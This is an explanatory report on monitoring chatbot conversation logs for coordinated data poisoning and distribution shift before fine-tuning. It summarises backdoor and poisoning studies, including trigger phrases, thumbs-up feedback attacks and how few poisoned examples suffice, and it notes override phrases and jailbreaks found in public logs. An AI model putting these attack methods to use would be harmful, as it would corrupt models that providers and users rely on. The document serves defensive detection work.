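# Detecting coordinated poisoning and distribution shift in conversation logs before fine-tuning

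## How conversation logs become training data and how an attacker gets into them

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is a risk for anyone who trains on text from strangers, as companies that run chatbots routinely do. They log what users type and how users rate the answers, and use part of those logs for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Anyone with an account can therefore try to influence what the next model learns.

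A provider has time to check conversation logs for signs of manipulation before training on them, such as a recurring odd phrase, a cluster of nearly identical conversations, accounts that act together, or a sudden change of topic. Ordinary users produce all of these too, so a monitor is only useful if it can distinguish manipulation from ordinary use.

Suppose a provider gathers 10,000 conversations in a month, and 100 of them come from someone who wants the next model to recommend a particular bank. In each of the 100, the user's question contains an odd phrase and the answer praises the bank. If the plan works, the trained model praises the bank whenever the phrase appears and behaves normally otherwise. This conditional behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026)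 also lists long text templates, topics and cues in another language as triggers. An attacker who wants the model to praise the bank in every conversation about money can poison the data without a trigger by leaving the phrase out. If the 100 conversations come from twenty accounts used for one plan, they are a coordinated submission, even if their texts differ.

In the same month, school examinations begin and requests for help with essays double. This is distribution shift, a change between two batches of data in how often topics, phrases, styles or ratings occur, whatever the cause. The bank conversations also cause a small shift, so a test for shift cannot by itself show whether anyone meant harm.

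A detector run over the month's log might flag 80 of the 100 poisoned conversations, a true positive rate (also called recall) of 80%. It might also flag 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1%. A reviewer would then have 179 conversations to read. The precision, the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned, would be about 45%, and it would be lower if the poison were rarer.

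### From the chat window to the training set

Whether a conversation can reach a training set depends first on a setting in the user's account. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro users, but the company does not by default train on data from business customers or API users. Opting out keeps a user's new conversations out of training unless the user rates an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, in which case OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

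Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans when the user allows it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists two other cases: conversations flagged for safety review, which may help train models for its safeguards team, and programmes that users explicitly join. The current policy took effect on October 8, 2025, postponed from September 28. Users who agree to training also agree to longer storage, up to five years according to the news report *Anthropic Privacy Update*.

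When its Keep Activity setting is on, Google may train its generative models on chats with its Gemini assistant and on the files, photos and screens that people share there. When the setting is off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. ConductAtlas, which monitors platforms' terms, reproduces the clause. So at both OpenAI and Google, a rating can bring a conversation into training that the user's settings would otherwise have kept out. This matters for an attacker mainly because the conversation's text is included with the rating.

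Providers describe the next steps only in outline. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions filters that reduce personal information, the removal of duplicate content, and a periodic review of how long the company needs to keep training data. OpenAI also filters spam, hate speech and adult material out of the web pages it collects. None of these steps is meant to catch poisoning. OpenAI says it removes duplicates to make the model less likely to repeat its training data. This would still weaken the simplest attack, because someone who submits the same text a hundred times would have one copy left. Slightly reworded copies could get through, depending on how loosely the filter defines a duplicate.

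*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) documents a whole pipeline in more detail. Meta AI ran the chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Visitors accepted terms that allowed selected conversations to be released for research, and could untick a box to keep any one conversation out. Each message from the bot had thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. Pressing thumbs down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, looks like spam, other), after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have done better. The team committed to removing identifying details before releasing the data. It planned to train in successive large batches and not to update the model during conversations, so a hostile message could not affect the model until the next batch, and monitors would have a chance to catch it first.

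The team expected hostile messages and planned to filter the training data by each user's record as well as by individual message. A monitor that compares accounts must be able to link each user's conversations, so the provider must either run it before removing the personal details that link them or replace each name with a stable pseudonym.

Ratings then determine what the model learns from the conversations that remain. A provider can train the model to imitate only the answers people liked, or it can use preference tuning, which is fine-tuning on judgements of which responses are better. Two preference-tuning methods recur in the experiments below. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses, each marked with a like or a dislike, which is the kind of data a thumbs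 button collects.

KTO gives each rated response a loss of 1 − σ(fβ[r − z]), which training reduces. Here r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the model in training than under a reference model, and z is a baseline that measures how far the two models differ on that prompt. The rating f is +1 for a like and −1 for a dislike, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is an increasing function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A like therefore makes the response more probable and a dislike makes it less probable, regardless of who gave the rating or why.

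### Three channels

In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attackers on fine-tuning by their access. Some can add samples to the training data, some can edit the model's weights, some publish tampered add-on components for others to download, and some can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. A chatbot user has at most the first kind of access, which Li and colleagues describe as the most common assumption in the literature. Attackers with this access can have very different powers, depending on which parts of a training example they can write.

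In direct submission, the contributor supplies both the prompt and the response. Contractors who write training examples do this, as do people who add to a public dataset that a provider later downloads. An attacker in this position can put the exact response they want into the data. Most poisoning experiments assume this much control, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary chat user can do.

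In hosted interaction, the user writes the prompt and the provider's own model writes the response, so an attacker has to get the model to produce the bad answer before anyone can train on it. Some designs weaken that protection. Shuster and colleagues point out that where the two sides of a chat play similar roles, a developer can train the model to imitate the human side directly, which means the user writes the target text. Free-text corrections after a thumbs down give users a similar opportunity. Gemini's handling of imported chats may do so too, because Google (2026) counts them as part of a user's activity, and they may contain answers that no Google model wrote.

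The feedback channel carries only ratings, so an attacker there can only make an existing answer look better or worse than it is. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Wang and colleagues reversed selected preference labels so that training would favour longer responses. The final model did write longer replies, but this is a modest success compared with planting a false claim. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their own attack, which changes what the model talks about, more serious. Wang's experiment also let the attacker choose which labels to reverse, whereas someone with one account can rate only the answers in their own chats.

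People have tried to corrupt learning systems outside the laboratory. Shuster and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as a public deployment with adversarial users. In 2018, Elie Bursztein described mass false reports sent to Gmail's spam filter. The Gmail reports are more like thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because each was an account holder's binary judgement of a message someone else had written.

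### Poisoning with prompts and thumbs

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *LLM Hypnosis* that a chat user can do more than nudge a model's style, even without writing any of the responses. They study the feedback channel, but their attacker chooses the prompts as well as the ratings, so strictly the attack combines feedback with hosted interaction.

The prompt tells the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the attacker presses thumbs up when it gives the false one. The choice is random because preference tuning works only if the model sometimes produces the false statement, so that the attacker can reward it, but not so reliably that there is little left to learn. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of samples and Qwen 2.5-7B in about 47%, while Zephyr-7B, a small open model, included it in 68% of its responses.

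Hillel and colleagues then built a training set of 2,000 examples, one tenth of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of feedback, and fine-tuned Zephyr on it, mainly with KTO. One target was a made-up animal, the "wag". The model picked the false description of the animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and 51% after it, or 65% when the attacker had also ended each poisoned prompt with the plain question ("What is a Wag?"). The rate rose from 34% to about 81% for invented financial news, and reached 53% for code that skips a security check. Scores on a short test of general knowledge changed very little, so a provider who looked only at benchmark scores would not have noticed the attack.

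Diluting the poison had a limited effect. In the financial case, the false answer still won 73% of the time when the training set had 10,000 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned examples all pull the model in one direction, while the clean ones pull in many directions and hardly oppose them.

Multiple-choice tests make the attack look more effective than it is on open questions, though. When asked open questions, the model still gave its old answers about the animal and the financial news after training on sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of open answers, but a provider's log is unlikely to be half poisoned. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with only 200 poisoned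 examples. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact that contradicts what it knows, and the results fit that explanation. This suggests that providers should worry more about insecure code than about the imaginary animal.

There is little evidence that the attack carries over to training methods other than KTO. With DPO, the false choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but KTO's rates were much higher, at 51% and 65%. They also used simulated logs, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

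The attack leaves a couple of hundred conversations in the log that share an unusual design, with ratings that all favour one claim. Their wording can differ. Hillel and colleagues tried several phrasings of the random-choice request and found no significant difference in the multiple-choice tests and a slight gain, about 2.5%, in the open-ended ones. A search for one fixed string would therefore miss much of an attack that varied the wording.

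### How few examples can suffice

Earlier work measured the danger by the share of the data that was poisoned. Baumgärtner and colleagues assumed an attacker who could submit data directly and wanted a model to mention a chosen organisation or product, such as Pfizer or Coca-Cola, favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 poisoned preference pairs to a set of about 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a set of about 44,000 (close to 5%).

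They used the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses and so steers the chatbot's later training. In the smaller set, reward models trained without the poison preferred the attacker's reply to the one people had originally liked in 14% to 31% of cases, depending on the sentiment. After poisoning, the figure was 80% to 95%. In the larger set it rose from 62–67% to around 90%, a smaller increase because the clean reward model already leaned towards the attacker's replies. In most of the experiments, one round of further training then at least doubled how often the chatbot produced the mentions the attacker wanted. The poisoned replies closely resembled the originals because a language model had written them on the pattern of real ones, and Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that detecting them in the data would not work as a defence. Training the reward model and the chatbot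 on separate data worked better.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with similar shares of poisoned data, 3% and 5%. When a trigger was present, poisoning raised the rate at which one model mentioned the attacker's chosen names by less than one percentage point on average, and raised another's by about 82 points. Larger models were not reliably safer. The effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share, but the share and the number of poisoned examples rise together in a dataset of fixed size, so such an experiment cannot separate their effects.

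Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the two separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Their best-known result is from pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. There, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 100 documents did not. Conversation logs usually enter training later, so their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant here.

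In one experiment, Souly and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless three trigger words followed. Each training set contained harmless instructions and two equal groups of harmful questions, one without the trigger and paired with refusals, the other with the trigger and paired with compliant answers. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and 7% of those that carried a similar phrase instead. It complied with none that had no trigger, so a safety test without the three words would have missed the backdoor.

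They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, this time with a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That range is at least 5% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

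Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Llama results. With n examples in total, b of them poisoned, the attack's success rate is roughly 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b). For 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% in a set of 1,000 and 49% in a set of 100,000, so adding clean examples still lowers the success rate. For 50, it gives 86% and 85%. They caution that small changes in the data can produce a different equation, so the formula is more useful for describing the trend than for forecasting.

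If this holds for conversation logs, collecting more clean data makes poisoning harder to detect but not much harder to carry out. Fifty to ninety poisoned examples in 100,000 would be hard to find, and a monitor that ignores anything below a set share of the log, such as 1%, would miss them all. Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, in a setting much closer to a real chatbot.

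These low counts depend on the attacker's access and the provider's training settings. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who could submit examples directly and fully control both prompt and response. They name outside contractors as a possible route but acknowledge that little research has examined how practical it is. Hillel's attacker had to work through the model's own answers and, apart from the code, needed far more examples to change open-ended answers at all. On 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned ones needed to pass 80% on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90 as Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

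Backdoors also weaken with further training. The Llama backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning and many clean examples followed. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 further examples that answered German questions in English brought the language-switching backdoor below 30%. Those examples directly countered the backdoor's behaviour, so a provider could choose them only after discovering or guessing what the attacker had planted.

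## Repetition and change in logs that nobody is known to have attacked

An attack like Hillel's leaves a couple of hundred similarly designed conversations in the log. A monitor can pick them out only if ordinary conversations rarely look alike. In public chat logs, ordinary conversations look alike very often, and their mix of topics and wording also shifts from month to month.

Most of the evidence comes from three collections. WildChat holds conversations from a free service on Hugging Face, a hosting platform for AI models, that let people talk to OpenAI's GPT models if they agreed to share what they typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gathered them between April and August 2023 from about 210,000 internet addresses, on a free site that required no registration (*LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023). The third collection comes from Chatbot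 Arena, a part of the same site that sends the user's prompt to two anonymous models and shows their answers side by side for comparison. It kept collecting data for years after August 2023.

Nobody has labeled the conversations in these logs as honest or poisoned, so the logs could contain poisoning that nobody knows about. Some users were certainly hostile, since Zheng and colleagues found conversations in which people had bypassed leading models' safeguards. Those people wanted forbidden answers, but the site did nothing to keep out anyone who wanted to influence a later model.

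The missing labels affect any test that uses such a log as its clean data. A researcher adds some poisoned examples, runs a detector, and counts everything else it flags as a false positive. If the log already contained poison, finding it would lower the detector's score.

### Repeated text

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) looked for templates in WildChat-4.8M, the release of WildChat that runs to July 2025. A template is a long piece of prompt text that recurs across many conversations with small changes. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, covering 39% of the data. Their percentages imply that roughly 1.25 million of about 3.2 million conversations are templated.

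The ten most common templates account for over 15% of conversations. The most frequent, used in about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Another 146,000 conversations use a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Others are used to label financial terms, tidy up lists of ingredients or translate recipes into French. The templates appear to come from people running their own software on a free chatbot.

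Some of these harmless-looking templates have features that a security monitor would probably search for. Three of the top ten include an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase that people also use to override a chatbot's rules. Two of the three are for processing job advertisements and the other is for writing about films in Russian, and together they account for nearly 73,000 conversations. Another 44,000 conversations are requests for synthetic data that contain odd tags in square brackets, roughly what a trigger might look like. A monitor that flagged every frequent, strange string would send its reviewers tens of thousands of these conversations.

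An attack could also be hard to notice among so many templates. If all 200 of Hillel's poisoned prompts had opened with the same 500 characters, they would have added one more entry to a list of 774.

How repetitive a log appears depends heavily on the rule for finding repeats. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues counted seven-word sequences in the opening prompts of an earlier, smaller release of WildChat and examined the most frequent ones by hand. One template accounted for 81,196 conversations. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of English conversations by about 20%, from 478,498 to 384,336.

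LMSYS-Chat-1M shrank much more under a cruder rule, which cut 777,000 English conversations to 295,000, a loss of 62%. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) wanted to study only prompts that a person had typed. They removed a conversation if its first message appeared more than three times in the data, or if the first or last 25 characters of that message matched another's.

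Some of the removed messages do look automatic. One, which asks the model to write a single dot and wait, appears almost 1,000 times, and Zheng and colleagues had already noticed clusters of prompts on one template that scripts may have submitted in batches. But the rule compares only 25 characters, and "What is the difference between" is longer than that, so the rule counts questions from two unrelated people as automated if both begin this way. The 62% is therefore better read as a measure of how often messages begin or end alike than as an estimate of automated traffic.

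Other researchers simply limit repetition. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) kept at most five WildChat prompts from any group that shared its first 100 characters when preparing data for *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study of model behaviour. They describe the groups as automated requests, such as those from image-generation and data-labelling bots. A provider could apply the same limit before training, but like removing duplicates, it would weaken only an attack that reused its wording.

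Prompts on Chatbot Arena often repeat. In a sample of 197,217 single-message conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, deduplication removed about 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March 2025. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word, or 9% counting near-copies, meaning prompts with almost identical embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). Arena users like puzzles, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and some of the repetition probably comes from people trying a favourite test on each new model.

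A monitor can handle this kind of repetition fairly easily, because a prompt that was already common in the reference window (the earlier batch that a new batch is compared with) gives little cause for alarm when it recurs. A prompt that suddenly becomes common for the first time is harder to handle, and WildChat contains many of those.

### The surge in WildChat after September 2024

Nine of the ten most common WildChat templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024. The number of conversations per day and the number of distinct addresses sending them rose sharply, while the share of conversations from addresses that had used the service before dropped steeply.

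Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the bursts to people who used the chat service as if it were an API, the interface through which programs normally send requests to a model. The templates' repetitive tasks and fixed wording support this. When Hicke and Tomlinson removed every templated conversation, the spikes shrank by more than half, but the number of users and conversations was still abnormal. They note that their strict definition probably misses other automated use, which may explain the rest, though nobody has established that it does. They limited their main analysis to the period before September 2024.

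A coordinated submission might also look like a flood of nearly identical text from previously unseen addresses. One program that kept changing its address would produce this pattern, and so would a popular app whose users each connected from their own address. The text doesn't show whether the sender meant to influence the next model or only wanted free answers. A provider that found the same surge in its log could reasonably leave it out of the training data without knowing which explanation was right.

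Commercial training logs may contain less of this traffic, since OpenAI by default leaves out requests that arrive through its API. WildChat's users also differ from those of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in the tasks they bring. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes of tasks are identical. WildChat's mix was 0.34 from that of Copilot's occasional users and 0.26 from that of its most active ones. A false positive rate measured on WildChat may therefore poorly predict how a monitor would do on the log of a mass-market chatbot.

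### Changed habits and new users

A log can drift because people change how they use a chatbot, or because different people start using it. Hicke and Tomlinson separated these causes with Copilot data from April to September 2024. They drew about 1,000 random conversations from each day to measure the service as a whole. They also took every conversation from 11,905 people to measure individual use. These people appeared to be new, since none of them had used Copilot in the previous three months.

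Over six months, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12% and broader research requests from 13% to 19%. A language model assigned these labels, and an earlier test of similar instructions found only moderate agreement with people. A change of one or two points would therefore mean little, but these changes are all six points or more.

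Hicke and Tomlinson measured the complexity of messages by sentence length and found that it rose by 6% to 10% for individual users between the first and last quarter of their active days. The change across the whole service was about three times as large. To explain the gap, they compared people who had started at different times. Those who joined later already behaved differently when they started, and the differences followed the overall trend, so the drift came mainly from new arrivals.

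An attacker who opens new accounts can cause a shift that comes entirely from those accounts. Copilot's ordinary growth produced the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that an attack took place.

WildChat, which covers a longer period, drifted further than Copilot and partly in the opposite direction. Between March 2023 and September 2024, text generation grew from 23% to 55% of conversations. Research requests, whose share had grown on Copilot, fell from 23% to 11%. A provider therefore has to use its own history, rather than another service's, to decide how much change is normal.

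People's wording settles faster than their choice of tasks. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated what WildChat users asked for from the phrases they put around it, such as "please" or "can you". They focused on 2,032 users with at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days. These users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, but mostly stopped adding new kinds of wording within about five sessions. Their fitted curves give about 14 kinds of request after 20 sessions, but only three or four kinds of wording.

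Early habits also lasted. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for other users. Users did not become more alike over time. The distance between two users' wording, where zero means identical, stayed at about 0.16 on average, while the distance between one user's successive sessions was 0.08 to 0.11.

These results give a monitor some reason to look more closely when an established account abruptly changes its phrasing, or when many accounts phrase things in the same way. But shared templates also make unrelated accounts sound alike, and people can change their phrasing when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when WildChat began to offer it. After the move, their wording became varied again, about as varied as a beginner's.

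Longer histories suggest that individuals do change. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and donate them. This yielded 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants raised a wider range of topics over time. Health topics were 33% more frequent with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and mental health topics were 19% more frequent. People also disclosed more kinds of personal information.

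This does not necessarily conflict with the Copilot results. Hicke and Tomlinson followed people for six months at most, while Karnam's participants had been active for almost two years on average, long enough for small changes to add up. They also joined at different times, so some of the difference between models may come from who was using each one.

The model itself causes some of the change in what users write. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the participant took up at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. When a model ends its answers by offering to do something more, many users will type some version of "yes, do that". A monitor that compared the months before and after such a release would detect the provider's own change as a simultaneous shift in what thousands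 of accounts write.

Smaller product changes can have a similar effect. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6.2% by January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A provider could explain some jumps, like the Chinese one, almost immediately by checking its monitors' alarms against a calendar of its own releases.

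OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) covers a much larger service. According to Karnam and colleagues' summary, most conversations involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing, and non-work use grew faster than work use. These trends cover all users together, so they don't show how much of the growth came from new users and how much from changed habits.

### Short histories and uncertain identities

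Comparing users with their own past behavior requires earlier conversations, which most users don't have. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million users and 4.7 million conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Nearly 95% of the users had a single conversation, about 99% had fewer than ten, and only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. If an attacker sent one poisoned conversation from each of 200 addresses, each address would have a single conversation on record, like almost all other users.

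People who return to a commercial chatbot through an account probably leave longer records. The donated ChatGPT histories average 460 conversations each, but Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so we can't tell from these histories what is typical. On Copilot, too, far more people were active for a few days than for many days.

WildChat identifies users by internet address, replacing each address with a hash, a code that stays the same for the same address without revealing it. Someone who chats once at home and once on a phone network can therefore appear as two users with one conversation each, so the 95% figure probably overstates how many people came only once. Conversely, hundreds of people at a university or office can share one address and appear as a single user with no consistent habits.

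Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared addresses before studying individuals. They dropped any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, about 0.2% of the total, but 677,000 conversations, or 21%. The filter is sensible for a study of ordinary users, but someone looking for poisoning would want to examine those addresses first, because it removes busy scripts as well as busy offices.

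Accounts are better evidence of identity. Hicke and Tomlinson trust their results about individuals more for Copilot than for WildChat because Microsoft identifies people by a combination of logins and cookies. Even so, an account is evidence only that somebody logged in, and one person can open many accounts.

Hashing also hides which addresses are on the same network. Neighbouring addresses rented from the same hosting company receive unrelated codes. A provider that still holds the original addresses can see that a few hundred seemingly unrelated users share a network, but a researcher with only the public data cannot.

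## Detecting repeated unusual phrases

A phrase monitor counts short runs of words in a new log and ranks those that have become much more common than they were in the reference window. It is well suited to detecting attacks with a fixed trigger, like the odd phrase in the bank example, because the attacker has to repeat the trigger for the model to learn it.

### Turning conversations into counts

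The monitor first normalises the text so that trivial differences don't split one phrase into several. It converts everything to lower case, collapses repeated spaces, removes invisible characters and gives each accented letter a single encoding. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "wrote" and "writes" both count as "write".

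Normalising text before counting phrases can erase a trigger. In one PoisonBench experiment, Fu and colleagues added "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned prompts, and the same phrase with 2022 or 2023 to the clean ones. A monitor that replaced every number with a placeholder would count these as one phrase that occurred in every prompt. It is safer to count phrases in the original text as well.

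A trigger found in the log may not be the only one that activates the backdoor. In the same experiment, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 when the prompt gave one of the poisoned years, and to 28 when it gave 2026, which appeared nowhere in the training data.

The monitor then extracts every sequence of a chosen number of words. Zhang and colleagues used three to five words, and the frequent sequences included ordinary chatbot phrases such as "you to act as" and "please write in English language". Longer sequences are more distinctive, but changing a single word breaks more of them. Even seven-word sequences aren't always unique. After removing near-duplicates from WildChat, Naous and colleagues split its users into separate groups and found that the opening prompts of two groups still shared about 4% of their seven-word sequences.

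The monitor should count single words as well as phrases. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter against triggers made of rare words placed at random positions in movie reviews. Filtering on single words cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 9%, but filtering on pairs of words left it at 100%, presumably because the words next to the trigger varied from review to review.

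For each phrase, the monitor records how many conversations contain it and how many distinct users sent those conversations. Repeats within a conversation don't add to the count. A million 100-word conversations contain 96 million five-word sequences in total. Many occur only once, and the monitor can discard them. The examples below assume that ten million phrases remain.

### Copies and near-copies

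If an attacker reuses a whole message, exact hashing can find the copies with little computation. A program converts each normalised message into a short code and counts how often each code appears. Identical messages always produce the same code, but changing one letter produces a different code, so this method misses near-copies.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, finds messages that are nearly the same. It treats each message as a set of short word sequences and compares two sets by their Jaccard similarity, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences the messages share divided by the number that occur in either.

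Calculating this for every pair in a million messages would take about 500 billion comparisons. MinHash instead applies a hash function to every sequence in a message and keeps only the smallest value. Each distinct sequence in the two messages combined is equally likely to give the smallest value, and the messages' values match only if both contain that sequence, so they match with probability J. With 100 hash functions, the share of matches estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.05.

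A program can then divide the 100 values into 20 bands of five and compare only messages that share all five values in at least one band. It finds a given pair with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. A 50-word prompt contains 46 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so J is 41/51, or about 0.80, and the program finds the pair more than 99.9% of the time. Changing five words spaced well apart lowers J to 21/71, or about 0.30, and the program finds the pair only about 4% of the time. MinHash with these settings can therefore detect prompts that fill one blank in a template differently, but not thorough rewordings.

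### Comparing a phrase with last month

The easiest comparison is to divide a word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on this ratio in *Phantom Transfer*, treating a reference count of zero as one to avoid dividing by zero. For a defender who knows nothing about the attack, they used Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, as the reference and set the cut-off so that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of Dolly, another public set.

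A ratio ignores how much evidence is behind it. A phrase that goes from 1 conversation to 20 scores the same as one that goes from 1,000 to 20,000. *Classy words*, a teaching notebook, warns that subtracting the two frequencies favours very common words.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a better score for finding the words that distinguish two sides of a political conflict. It compares the odds of a word on each side and divides the difference by its standard error. For a phrase that each conversation either contains or lacks, the calculation is:

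δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ − y₁ + α)] − ln[(y₀ + α) / (n₀ − y₀ + α)]

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₀ + α)]

Here the phrase appears in y₁ of this month's n₁ conversations and y₀ of last month's n₀. The pseudo-count α is a small number that represents a prior expectation and keeps the formula defined when a count is zero. An analyst can give each phrase its own α, based on how common it was over a longer period. The standard error is larger for rare phrases, which stops them from dominating the list.

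Suppose a phrase occurs in 40 of 1,000,000 conversations this month and occurred in 2 of 1,000,000 last month. With α = 1, the difference in log-odds is close to ln(41/3), or 2.6. The standard error is √(1/41 + 1/3), or 0.60, so z is about 4.4.

### Testing ten million phrases at once

A z-score of 4.4 would be strong evidence that a phrase's frequency had changed if someone had chosen the phrase in advance. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, according to topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to software that calculates the score. But if the monitor tests ten million phrases and none has really changed, about 250,000 will score above 1.96 by chance, and around 60 will score at least 4.4.

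The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, each of the ten million tests must have a false alarm rate of at most 5 in a billion, which requires a z-score of about 5.7. This phrase's unrounded score of 4.37 is below that threshold. It would also be just below the threshold of 4.42 that would apply if the monitor tested only 10,000 phrases.

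Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict correction in 1995 that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged phrases. The monitor sorts the phrases from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme by chance. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests, and flags the first k phrases. This suits a review queue because a reviewer can tolerate a few false alarms.

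The log-odds score is also a poor approximation when counts are small. If the phrase were equally common in both months, each of its 42 conversations would be equally likely to fall in either one. The chance of two or fewer falling in the earlier month would then be 904/2⁴², about 2 in ten billion. The phrase easily passes the Bonferroni threshold under this exact test, although its log-odds score did not.

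The difference matters most for new phrases. With α = 1, a phrase that nobody used last month must appear in about 300 conversations this month to reach a log-odds score of 5.7, while the exact test needs only 28. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 50 to 90 examples, so a monitor that relied on the log-odds score alone could miss a new trigger planted in that many examples, even if they all contained the same words. It makes sense to use the exact test for small counts and the log-odds score for ranking the rest.

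Both calculations assume that conversations are independent, which is false if one person's script sent all 40. A provider should therefore also check how much phrase frequencies normally varied between earlier months. A significant result only means that the phrase probably became more common, which a popular new template could also cause.

### Bursts within the month

Monthly totals hide whether the 40 conversations came on one afternoon or over four weeks. Jon Kleinberg's burst detection, from *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002), uses the timing. In its simplest form, it assumes that a phrase is always in one of two states, a normal one with rate p₀ and a busy one with a higher rate p₁ = s × p₀. If r of a day's d conversations contain the phrase, assigning state i to that day costs:

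−ln[C(d, r) × pᵢʳ × (1 − pᵢ)ᵈ⁻ʳ]

C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r conversations from d. A state's cost for a day is low when its rate fits that day's count. Moving from the normal state to the busy one adds γ ln T to the cost, where T is the number of days and a larger γ means that stronger evidence is needed to declare a burst. Moving back adds no cost. The program finds the sequence of states with the lowest total cost, and a burst's weight is how much better the busy state fits those days than the normal state does.

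In the example, the phrase occurs in 42 conversations over 60 days, or 0.7 a day on average. With s = 2 and γ = 1, the penalty for moving to the busy state is ln 60, about 4.1. If this month's 40 conversations are spread evenly, the burst has a weight of about 6.7 and just qualifies. If they all arrive within two days, its weight is about 26. A patient attacker can lower the score by spreading out submissions. Ordinary templates can also score highly, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that nine of the ten most common ones in WildChat-4.8M arrived in bursts.

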